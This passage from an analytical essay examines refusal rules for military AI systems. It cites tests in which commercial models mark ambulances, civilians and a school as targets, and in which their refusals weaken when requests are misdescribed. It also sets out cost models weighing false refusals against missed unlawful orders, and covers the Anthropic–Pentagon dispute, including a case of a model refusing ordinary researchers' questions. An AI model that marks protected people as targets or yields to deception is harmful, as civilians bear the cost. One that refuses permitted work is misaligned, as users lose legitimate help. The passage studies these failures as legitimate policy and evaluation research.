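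The scenarios are historical, so a model might remember how a battle ended and how people judged it afterwards. Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models could recall. Their stricter memory check requires a model's internal probabilities, so they could run it only on open models. Some of the closed models' advantage may therefore come from memory.

The benchmark compares models with two experts' annotations rather than with military lawyers at work. To show whether a model's error rate is lower or higher than the lawyers', a study would need to give a larger group of them the same scenarios and time limit. None of the studies described here does this.

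### Marking targets in images

A model given a written scenario can read that there is a hospital, but a model on a drone has to recognise the hospital in camera images. Researchers at Vals AI, a company in San Francisco that evaluates models, tested commercial models on drone and satellite images and published the results on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* describes a test set on a computer-generated battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, civilians, villages and ambulances. The researchers asked the models to mark military targets.

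GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in 6 per cent of its replies and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 36 per cent. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* gives rates of 71 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 73 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 79 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

These percentages measure how often the models complied, not how accurately they marked targets, because a box around an ambulance counts as much as a box around a tank. Marking military targets is also an ordinary, lawful task in an army, so a refusal by a model fielded for that job would be a false refusal. Vals had good reason to treat refusal as the safe answer, because it was testing whether public models have safeguards against a use that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit. A low score is therefore reassuring about the public product, but it is little help to a commander who wants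 to know whether the model can tell a tank from an ambulance.

The models' mistakes with images are more relevant. Claude Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in a single scene, about 14 civilians. Several models marked soldiers who were surrendering. In another experiment, the models received images of the aftermath of simulated strikes, and many continued to mark civilians even when the images clearly showed wounded or dead people. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 helped identify two small children and four adults who were civilians or surrendering soldiers. It refused to continue only after the simulated explosives hit them.

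The clearest test of recognition used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. A strike on 28 February 2026 reportedly killed more than 150 people at the school, most of them children. The researchers asked each model 32 times to identify military objectives. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military objective 22 times, and OpenAI's models never did. The experiment does not show that any model had a role in the strike.

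Marking the compound but not the school would have been a good answer. A model that marked nothing would also have avoided marking the school, so the count should be paired with a count of how often the model correctly marked the compound. The count also doesn't explain the 22 failures. The model may have mistaken the school for a barracks, an error of perception, or recognised it as a school and still treated it as a military objective, an error of law.

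Vals found that refusals often weakened when the researchers misdescribed the request. A model's refusals in ordinary use are therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to someone who lies to it.

Results for one model are also a poor guide to how its successor will behave, so an army that replaced its model would have to repeat the tests. NDTV reports that in the satellite tests, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, picked out a target in 6 per cent of its replies, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92 per cent. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok models fell from 44 per cent to 13 per cent.

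The study has other limits. Vals called it a simplified experiment, had no access to the models that companies adapt for governments, and left out the legal checks and human oversight of a real targeting process. According to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*, the researchers did not ask the models to decide on strikes, which the models usually refused to do. But an autonomous weapon could use the marks without a decision from the model, so such refusals would not protect the people in the boxes.

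Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests such as locating people from fragments of information. Anthropic found that models could do some tasks that previously required scarce, highly trained experts. But locating someone does not establish that he is a lawful target, so progress on these tests could make a system more dangerous without making it better at refusing unlawful orders.

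### Surrender, wounds and emblems

MinAI and other versions of the narrow rule depend on recognising a few protected people and signs. The Vals images included some of them, but the test used general-purpose models and synthetic pictures, so its results are weak evidence of how well a detector trained for this job would perform. Such a detector might do much better on the same pictures and still fail in smoke. None of the studies above gives a success rate for recognising surrender from a moving drone, at different distances or in poor light. Public evidence of that kind would be the minimum for trusting a weapon to make this judgement.

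A single image may not be enough to recognise surrender. A soldier with one arm raised could be giving up or throwing a grenade, and a few seconds of video would usually show which. The test would therefore need video of both, as well as of soldiers waving to friends or carrying wounded comrades. Actors can perform these scenes, but frightened people in a real trench may behave in ways the actors did not rehearse.

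There has been more public work on detecting wounds, although for medical purposes. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run a competition in which teams use drones and ground robots to find casualties and assess their injuries from a distance. Technology that succeeds at this would help a weapon find the wounded, but it would not be enough to decide whether the law protects them, because that also depends on whether they have stopped fighting.

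Emblems are the easiest of these to test, but a red cross that is conspicuous in daylight can almost disappear on a thermal camera, which measures heat rather than colour. An annex to Additional Protocol I recommends painting the red part over black primer to help infrared instruments identify it. A detector that recognises every emblem in sharp colour photographs may therefore miss one at night, especially if it was painted without the primer, so tests should use the camera that the weapon carries.

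Real operations would reveal failures that no test anticipated. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) draws lessons from the failures of driverless cars and recommends more partnerships for testing military AI. American regulators require companies that operate driverless cars on public roads to report crashes. Armed forces could keep a similar record of each emblem or surrender that their software missed. They would also have to record the lawful attacks that it blocked, because a blocked attack leaves no wreckage to investigate.

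### Matched orders

Developers' safety tests do not fill these gaps. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) point out that the tests that determine whether a model is safe to sell do not cover international law or military decision support. They also criticise AI companies for drawing red lines around extreme cases, such as fully autonomous weapons, while helping to build software that selects and prioritises targets for people to approve.

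The missing test would use pairs of orders that differ in one legally decisive fact. For example, both orders could tell a drone to destroy a hospital from which the enemy is firing. In both cases, video shows the attacks continuing, few patients remain inside, no troops are under fire and there is time for a warning. In the first case, the log records a warning that the enemy ignored. In the second, nobody has given one. A model that reacts only to the word "hospital" would treat both orders alike and get one of them wrong.

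Military lawyers from several states would grade every file independently, without seeing any model's answer. They would decide whether the attack is lawful and, if not, whether it is manifestly unlawful. Files on which the lawyers disagree should stay in the test as a separate group. A system with a narrow rule should carry out those orders, so if it refuses many of them, its threshold is too low. A second group of lawyers and some ordinary soldiers could take the same test to provide the human comparison that current benchmarks lack.

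The results should include two error rates:

missed unlawful orders ÷ all unlawful orders, and

false refusals ÷ all lawful orders.

A single accuracy figure would not distinguish between refusing lawful orders and obeying unlawful ones. On a test of 500 matched pairs, each with one lawful and one unlawful order, a model that refused every order and a model that obeyed every order would both score 50%. The results should also show separately how often a system obeys manifestly unlawful orders, since a system designed to refuse only those will carry out other unlawful orders. How many errors an army could tolerate depends partly on how often the system receives unlawful orders.

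The test would have to be large. If a system misses none of 300 unlawful orders, its true miss rate on similar orders could still be about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The same uncertainty applies to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's perfect record on 322 requests. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 unlawful orders with no misses. Engineers would also need separate sets for darkness, bad weather and each type of camera.

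Each test order should also come in two versions, one with the facts written out and one with only the video, maps and messages that the system would have in operation. If a model refuses correctly when told in writing that the targets have surrendered, but attacks when it has to recognise the surrender from video, teaching it more law will not help because it failed to identify the facts.

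## What each rule does with the same orders

Suppose a military AI system receives 100,000 orders, of which 100 are unlawful. Under a narrow rule, it refuses 40 of the unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 1 in 10,000 lawful ones. Under a broad rule, it refuses 85 of the unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 200 in 10,000 lawful ones. These numbers are illustrative, because no public test measures such rates for a system in the field.

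The narrow rule produces about 10 false refusals, so 40 of its 50 refusals, or 80 per cent, are right. The broad rule produces about 2,000 false refusals, so only about 4 per cent of its refusals are right. A system using the broad rule obeys 98 per cent of lawful orders, but there are so many lawful orders that the 2 per cent it refuses far outnumber the unlawful ones.

The broad rule also stops 45 unlawful orders that the narrow rule lets through, but it produces about 44 extra false refusals for each of them. That is acceptable if a false refusal means a two-minute delay, but not if it leaves engineers stranded in a minefield.

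People also have to review the refusals. Buzatu's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), which discusses the war in Iran, assumes that properly reviewing one AI targeting recommendation takes 15 to 30 minutes. At that pace, reviewing the refusals would take 12 to 25 hours under the narrow rule and about 500 to 1,000 hours under the broad rule.

### How common unlawful orders are

Let q be the share of orders that are unlawful, s the share of unlawful orders that the system refuses, and f the share of lawful orders that it refuses. The share of refusals that are right is

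s × q ÷ (s × q + f × (1 − q)).

The table keeps s and f as above and changes only q.

| Unlawful orders per 100,000 | Narrow rule: refusals that are right | Broad rule: refusals that are right | Extra false refusals for each extra unlawful order that the broad rule stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 0.4% | 442 |
| 100 | 80% | 4% | 44 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 30% | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 83% | 0.4 |

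The broad rule therefore produces the largest share of mistaken refusals in a disciplined force, which needs the rule least because its commanders rarely give unlawful orders. In a platoon like Calley's on the morning of My Lai, nearly every order to shoot was unlawful, so almost all refusals would have been right. But a state has to choose the rule before it knows which commanders will give orders like Calley's.

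The share also depends on the type of order. Most orders to bomb a military airfield are lawful, while hardly any orders to fire on an unarmed crowd are. A system could require strong evidence before refusing the first kind and much less before refusing the second.

In reality, s and f would change too. When a war starts suddenly, planners make more mistakes and the system has less time to collect evidence, so unlawful orders become more common and the system gets worse at recognising them.

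### The cost of each mistake

How sure a system should be before it refuses depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that an order is unlawful, F the cost of a false refusal and M the cost of a missed unlawful order. If the system refuses, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it obeys, the expected cost is p × M. Refusing is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F,

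which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M).

If obeying an unlawful order is as bad as refusing a lawful one, the system should refuse whenever the order is more likely unlawful than lawful. If obeying an unlawful order is nine times worse, the system should refuse whenever the probability that the order is unlawful is above 10 per cent.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a strike on the truck with the mortar is unlawful. If the mortar will shell a village unless the drone fires now, a false refusal may be as bad as an unlawful strike. The threshold for refusal is then 50 per cent, so the drone should fire. If another drone will arrive in ten minutes and the mortar crew is asleep, a false refusal might be only a tenth as bad as an unlawful strike. The threshold then falls to 9 per cent, so the drone should wait, even though the evidence about the truck is the same.

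We can rank the rules in the opening example by weighing the same harms. Moving from no refusal to the narrow rule catches 40 more unlawful orders but adds 10 false refusals. That is worthwhile unless a false refusal is more than four times as bad as a missed unlawful order. Moving from the narrow rule to the broad one is worthwhile only if a missed unlawful order is more than 44 times as bad as a false refusal. Between those limits, the narrow rule does the least harm. With 1,000 unlawful orders instead of 100, the threshold for the broad rule drops from 44 to 4.4.

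If the designers of a narrow rule demand 99 per cent certainty, F ÷ (F + M) must equal 0.99, so F must be 99 times M. They are treating a false refusal as 99 times worse than carrying out an unlawful attack. Even the 95 per cent threshold in "How 'manifestly unlawful' could be defined for a machine" implies that a false refusal is 19 times worse. A false refusal might do that much harm if it let a missile hit a city, but most lawful attacks are much less important. The harm these two mistakes usually do therefore cannot justify such a high threshold, and a defender of the narrow rule needs another argument.

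### Other reasons for a high threshold

One such argument is that the system's probabilities may be wrong. Suppose engineers tune the broad rule on a test in which half the orders are unlawful. In that test, 85 of every 87 refusals are right, so the software learns to give the orders it refuses a probability of about 98 per cent of being unlawful. In the field, where only 100 of 100,000 orders are unlawful, just 4 per cent of those refusals would be right. Requiring a probability of 99 per cent before the system refuses is a crude protection against this overconfidence.

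Engineers could correct the probabilities if they knew how common unlawful orders were. But commanders who give such orders have good reason to hide them, and honest commanders may never learn that their order was unlawful. This uncertainty supports a high threshold for now, but the case for one would be weaker if armies kept better records and tested the software against them.

Another argument is that a commander cannot coordinate an operation if every machine refuses whenever its own cost estimate favours refusal. Designers could count this disruption as part of F, but the disruption would have to be enormous for F to reach 99 times M.

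The argument is stronger as a claim about authority. Article 57 leaves proportionality to planners and commanders, so there is some reason for the machine to accept their judgment when reasonable commanders could disagree. But a commander has no special authority over whether a building is a school, so respect for command doesn't justify deference on facts that the software can check.

### Four orders

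The table applies the rules to four orders, two of them from real attacks. Nobody gave a modern AI system either of those two orders, so the results are judgements about what each rule would probably do.

| Order | No refusal | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb an apartment block to kill a commander; 15 civilians are expected to die | Strikes | Strikes | Depends on how many deaths the designers allow for such a target |
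| Shoot down an approaching aircraft (Iran Air 655) | Fires | Probably fires | Probably holds fire, if it checks the radar data itself |
| Strike a building that an old record lists as military (Minab) | Strikes | Strikes, unless a list of protected sites includes the school | Waits until somebody verifies the record |
| Fire on peaceful protesters at home | Fires | Refuses only if the rule covers policing | Refuses if it recognises them as civilians |

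### Fifteen people in an apartment block

An enemy brigade commander, who is a lawful target, is asleep in the block. The strike's legality depends on whether 15 deaths are excessive compared with the advantage of killing him. Military lawyers could disagree, so the narrow rule leaves the decision to the person who ordered the strike.

Under the broad rule, the result depends on the limit the designers set for a brigade commander, because "excessive" is hard to calculate, as "The case for testing every attack" explains.

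The formula doesn't solve this. If half of all military lawyers would call the strike unlawful, a designer might set p at 50 per cent and have the system refuse whenever M is greater than F, but the designer would then be settling a legal dispute by choosing a number.

The broad rule does help with the facts behind the decision. The system might find that refugees have moved into the block and the correct forecast is 40 deaths, or that a safer method would work just as well, and so prevent a strike based on a bad estimate or a careless choice of method. But if the commander knows the correct figure and places too little value on the neighbours' lives, the system cannot prevent the strike unless somebody else has set a limit that he exceeds.

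### A climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. The official American investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the airliner was climbing inside its assigned air route and transmitting a civilian code. The ship's equipment had recorded this correctly.

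An order to shoot down an attacking fighter is lawful, so a system that judged only the wording of the order would obey. A system that applied a narrow rule to the radar data would probably obey too, because the evidence that the aircraft was an airliner hardly amounted to 99 per cent certainty. A fighter can transmit a civilian code, and the aircraft had taken off from an airport that the Iranian military also used and had not answered the ship's warnings.

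The broad rule is more likely to block this shot. Its distinction check would have compared the claim that the aircraft was descending with the recorded altitude, which did not match. Grimal and Pollard want target verification to continue throughout an attack, so the system would have detected the mismatch again with each new radar reading. But the check works only if it uses the original data. If the software had accepted "descending F-14" from an operator, it would have approved the shot.

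Holding fire was also dangerous. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. As a rough illustration, suppose a false refusal leads to 37 deaths and shooting down the airliner kills 290 people. The threshold is then 37 ÷ 327, or about 11 per cent, and the ship should hold its fire unless it is at least 89 per cent sure that the aircraft is hostile. If the missiles might sink the ship and kill 300 sailors, the threshold rises to about 51 per cent.

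The Vincennes crew misread correct data, so a refusal rule might have helped them. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after its software misclassified the aircraft, and a refusal rule that relied on that classification would have allowed the shot.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Minab school that appears in the Vals image tests. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and a military database still listed it as part of the base.

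Evidence contradicting the record was easy to find. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes a fence put up between 2013 and 2016, new public entrances, a painted sports field and years of online presence. The Los Angeles Times reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

The strike went ahead with no refusal rule, and a narrow rule might not have stopped it, because the illegality was not manifest from the file. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. A closed list of protected sites could have caught the error, but only if it drew on public maps or other current sources instead of the database that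 contained the mistake.

The broad rule's precautions check could have compared the date of the last verification with the date of the strike and withheld the target until somebody looked at a recent image. This would not have required judging how many deaths were excessive. Recognising the school in that image is a separate task, which some models failed in the Vals tests.

Such a check would have stopped many other strikes that day. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites a CNN report that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Most of the old records may still have been correct, but refusing to strike a real base was not a false refusal if checking the record was feasible. In that case, an order to strike without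 checking breached the duty to take precautions, even if the building turned out to be a barracks.

Checking the targets was probably feasible. Buzatu calculates that reviewing 500 recommendations in a day would take 16 to 32 reviewers working in three shifts, not counting commanders and lawyers. Twice as many reviewers could have handled 1,000 targets, and they could have started on fixed sites weeks earlier. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The attackers' best reply is that they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and delay would have made that harder. That is a reason to check the most urgent targets first, but it does not explain why nobody checked the others beforehand.

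The Los Angeles Times reports that some staff at US Central Command expected the Maven Smart System, the decision aid that combined their targeting data, to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Users who wrongly believe that a system tests every attack may stop checking for themselves, which leaves them worse off than users who know it tests nothing. After the strike, Palantir added a tool that looks for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target. An unnamed person said the tool had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many false alarms it had raised.

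These accounts depend heavily on anonymous officials. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that the Pentagon's own investigation was nearly complete but that officials planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest.

### Protesters at home

A government orders armed drones to fire on a peaceful crowd in its own capital. Anyone would recognise this as a crime. If the killing is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, it is a crime against humanity, and the Rome Statute treats every order to commit one as manifestly unlawful.

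A narrow rule built for war could allow an order to use lethal force against peaceful protesters, because neither MinAI's list nor the draft definition proposed earlier covers peaceful protests. The designers would have to add a rule on policing, such as the 1990 United Nations principle that police may intentionally use lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. The narrow rule would then work well, since few lawful orders resemble this order.

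A broad rule would probably stop the attack because its distinction check would detect unarmed civilians, but it would still be applying the wrong law. Suppose one man in the crowd belongs to an armed group and is standing quietly with a rifle on his back. In a war, an attack on him could be lawful even if it killed a bystander, provided the expected harm was not excessive. Police could not shoot him merely for belonging to the group. A system that applied only the law of attack might therefore approve a strike that would be murder in peacetime.

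Either rule can also fail if the government describes the crowd as armed insurgents and the software accepts that description. Neither rule helps if the government can send older weapons that have no refusal rule.

### Blocking some attacks and warning about others

Designers could combine the two rules so that the system blocks manifestly unlawful orders and warns people about doubtful ones. In the opening example, it would block 40 unlawful orders and 10 lawful ones. It would warn people about the other orders that the broad rule catches, of which 45 are unlawful and about 1,990 are lawful.

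Suppose reviewers cancel 30 of those 45 unlawful orders and wrongly cancel 1 per cent of the lawful ones, or about 20. The mixed rule then stops 70 unlawful orders and causes about 30 false refusals. It stops 30 more unlawful orders than the narrow rule and causes far fewer false refusals than the broad one. Leaving aside the time reviewers need, the broad rule would do less harm than the mixed rule if a missed unlawful order were more than about 130 times as bad as a false refusal.

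On Buzatu's assumption, reviewing the orders that trigger warnings would take 500 to 1,000 hours. Reviewing all 100,000 orders equally carefully would take 25,000 to 50,000 hours. Only 2 per cent of the orders trigger warnings, and among them reviewers would find 45 of the 60 unlawful orders that the system did not block.

The mixed rule's weakness is that only one in 45 of its warnings is correct. An operator who sees ten warnings a day would wait four or five days for a correct one, and might have stopped reading them by then. If operators dismiss every warning, the mixed rule stops no more unlawful orders than the narrow rule and also wastes their time.

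Something like this may have happened before the Minab strike. According to the CNN report that Aydogan relays, the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about records that needed fresh verification, and commanders set those alerts aside. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* adds that two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision directly contributed to the strike. The alerts concerned the age of the data, so the commanders may not have known that the building was a school. But if CNN's account is right, the system correctly identified the problem and its warnings did not prevent the strike.

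Under a better mixed rule, the system would handle doubts about facts differently from doubts about law. For the apartment block, it could show the commander the casualty estimate and any safer options, ask for his reasons and let him decide. For an old record of a fixed site, it could withhold the target until somebody had compared the record with a recent image. That is stronger than a warning but much milder than a permanent refusal, because the commander can still attack once the check confirms the target.

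The formula supports this difference. A barracks will usually still be there tomorrow, so F is small and even modest doubt justifies waiting. An aircraft approaching a ship may leave the crew only minutes to act, so F can be very large. In that case, the software could interrupt the crew with the one fact that contradicts their belief, such as "altitude increasing", instead of adding another figure to a crowded screen.

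If an officer can tick a box marked "verified" without opening the new image, commanders in a hurry can bypass the check as easily as a warning. The software could instead require the image's date and the name of the analyst who examined it, and withhold the target if either is missing.

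## Who decides that an order is unlawful, and who may override the machine

A refusal rule can come from the state that fields the system, the commander who uses it or the company that trained the model. Whoever writes the rule can usually relax it, so a rule written only by the person who gives an unlawful order will not stop them.

### Rules written by the state

The state has the best claim to write the rule because it is responsible for the attack under international law. It can also apply one rule to all its forces and test it before deployment. States already employ people who could do this work, including weapons reviewers and the legal advisers that Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to make available to commanders.

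Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that the state should own the refusal rule even when it buys the model. The model would only analyse, and state-owned software would check its output, refer difficult cases upwards, require a person's approval before any use of force and log the result. An army could then replace the model without losing the rule.

Wei and Shu worry that a supplier's update can change what a model is willing to do. In the Vals tests, Claude Opus 5.5 picked out targets far more often than Opus 4.5, which supports their concern. An update could also remove a rule that exists only in a model's training. But Wei and Shu's paper is conceptual. It reports no experiments and withholds the inner workings of the design it promotes.

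Their design would restrain a colonel who wanted to commit a crime, but not a government that did, because the government would control the checks. Weapons reviews have a similar limit, because the reviewers usually work for the government's own defence ministry. They also examine a weapon before anyone has given it an order.

Governments can also change their policies quickly. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons. A refusal rule in a statute would last longer, since the legislature would have to repeal it in public.

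### Rules written by the commander

Commanders already forbid some lawful attacks through rules of engagement. A commander might ban strikes within 200 metres of a clinic during a vaccination campaign. He knows the operation better than a ministry lawyer does, and he can change the limit the same afternoon if the campaign ends early.

A commander should be able to lift a ban he imposed for his own reasons, but not a ban on shooting people who have surrendered. The software therefore has to record who made each rule and show this when it refuses an order. If it displays only "attack not permitted", a commander who often lifts his own limits may lift one required by law without noticing.

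### Rules written by the company

The company that trains a model knows more than its customers about where the model fails. It also stands outside the chain of command, so its refusals might continue even if a government decides to break the law.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes a similar approach. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, it tells Claude to consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable and whether the action is open or secret. Claude may object or decline, but it may not deceive or sabotage the people it works for.

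This covers the order to attack protesters better than a rule based only on the law of war, but it does not set out the principles of distinction or proportionality. The document applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. An army therefore cannot assume that its own version of Claude would behave this way.

The main objection to company rules is that nobody elected the company. It rarely sees the facts of an attack, it may drop a limit to win a contract, and it may sell to several armies that interpret the law differently. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that armed forces face operational uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful military uses. Wei and Shu add that a supplier gains leverage because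 it could withdraw, even if it means no harm.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

These arguments led to two lawsuits in 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the dispute in detail. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a version for national security customers called Claude Gov. Its terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

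These prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov might not have refused a request that broke them.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry in a memorandum on AI strategy, which told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

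Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth met him on 24 February and called the concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department.

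Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from Pentagon work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same product as a danger to national security and as indispensable.

On 26 February, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted, though he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next day, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors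 from any commercial activity with it.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes. Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum, writing that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in operational decisions and might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. According to his later account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits.

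Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

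Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for protected speech without first giving it a chance to respond. She held that the statute, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system, does not cover an open disagreement about contract terms. She also accepted evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

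On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other statute, a 2018 procurement law, and upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. The question, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic could not access a deployed model, but it trained each new version, and the Pentagon could not use the old one for ever.

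Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Lin, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to solve the problem. The incident shows that false refusals happen, but it is weak evidence about a model adapted for the military.

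Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law targeted deliberate subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It claimed that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

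For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the federal court's ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government.

### What "all lawful purposes" leaves open

A contract for "all lawful purposes" does not name anyone to judge what is lawful. In practice the Pentagon's commanders and lawyers decide first, and a court may never review a particular strike. If they conclude that bombing a refinery is lawful because its profits fund the enemy, a supplier who cannot see the prompts has no opportunity to disagree.

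In principle, the phrase is compatible with a narrow rule, because a model that refused only manifestly unlawful orders and made no mistakes would never withhold a lawful use. But real models sometimes refuse lawful orders by mistake, and the Pentagon could treat each false refusal as a breach of contract. A workable contract would state how many false refusals the buyer will tolerate and how the parties will measure them.

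The appeals court's reasoning creates a further risk for suppliers. If training a model to follow restrictions can count as manipulation whatever the motive, a company that trained its model to refuse war crimes might also receive the label. The court did not decide such a case. It dealt with the Pentagon's fear of losing functions that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, which do not include killing prisoners. A supplier might still avoid the risk by not training its model to refuse any orders.

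Anthropic's two exceptions do not separate lawful orders from unlawful ones either. Using an autonomous drone to attack tanks in an empty desert may be lawful but would break Anthropic's terms. If a planner used Claude to prepare a disproportionate strike for a general to approve, neither exception would apply, even though the strike would not be a "lawful use". The exceptions are therefore a poor model for a rule on unlawful orders.

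Anthropic's argument about reliability is better than its claim to a special role. A manufacturer that knows its brakes fail above a certain speed has good reason to set a limit, even where the law allows drivers to go faster. The army can likewise test whether an AI system is unreliable, and ask for the limit on its use to be removed once the system improves. It cannot test a company's moral objections this way, but a company that has them can decline the contract.

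The state should therefore set the core legal requirements of a refusal rule, preferably in a published statute. Commanders can add limits for a particular operation, and companies should disclose every refusal they have trained into the model. This arrangement still depends on the government wanting such a rule, and a company's independent refusals are most valuable when the government doesn't want one.

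### What happens after a refusal

Grimal and Pollard's three kinds of refusal suit different orders. Passive refusal, which lets the commander give a similar order, suits a doubtful case, because he may have mistyped a coordinate or may know something the system does not. It is a poor response to an order to kill prisoners, because if the system explains which words or facts made it stop, the commander can change them and try again. Active refusal, which rejects only the order at hand, also lets him try again, though with less help from the system.

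Preventative refusal closes the loophole by barring similar orders, but it can block too much. Suppose a system refuses an order to shell captives in a prison yard, then bars all further attacks on the yard. If enemy troops later storm it, the defenders may need fire support a few metres from the captives. The block should therefore protect the captives rather than the whole yard, and allow a new assessment when the facts change.

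The system could also refer doubtful cases to a legal adviser. Under Additional Protocol I, legal advisers only advise, so a state that wanted their answer to bind the commander would have to give them a veto. It might give them one over attacks on hospitals but leave proportionality to the commander, who has to weigh the military advantage.

Every refusal should leave a permanent record of the order, the evidence, the rule, the model's version and the human response. Wei and Shu would log similar details. The unit that gave the order should not be able to edit the record, and somebody outside the unit should read it, because a log that only the commander's own staff can open would do little to deter him.

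The table applies these responses to three orders for an armed drone.

| Order | Response | If the radio link is down |
|---|---|---|
| Kill prisoners | Active refusal, then a preventative block | Hold fire |
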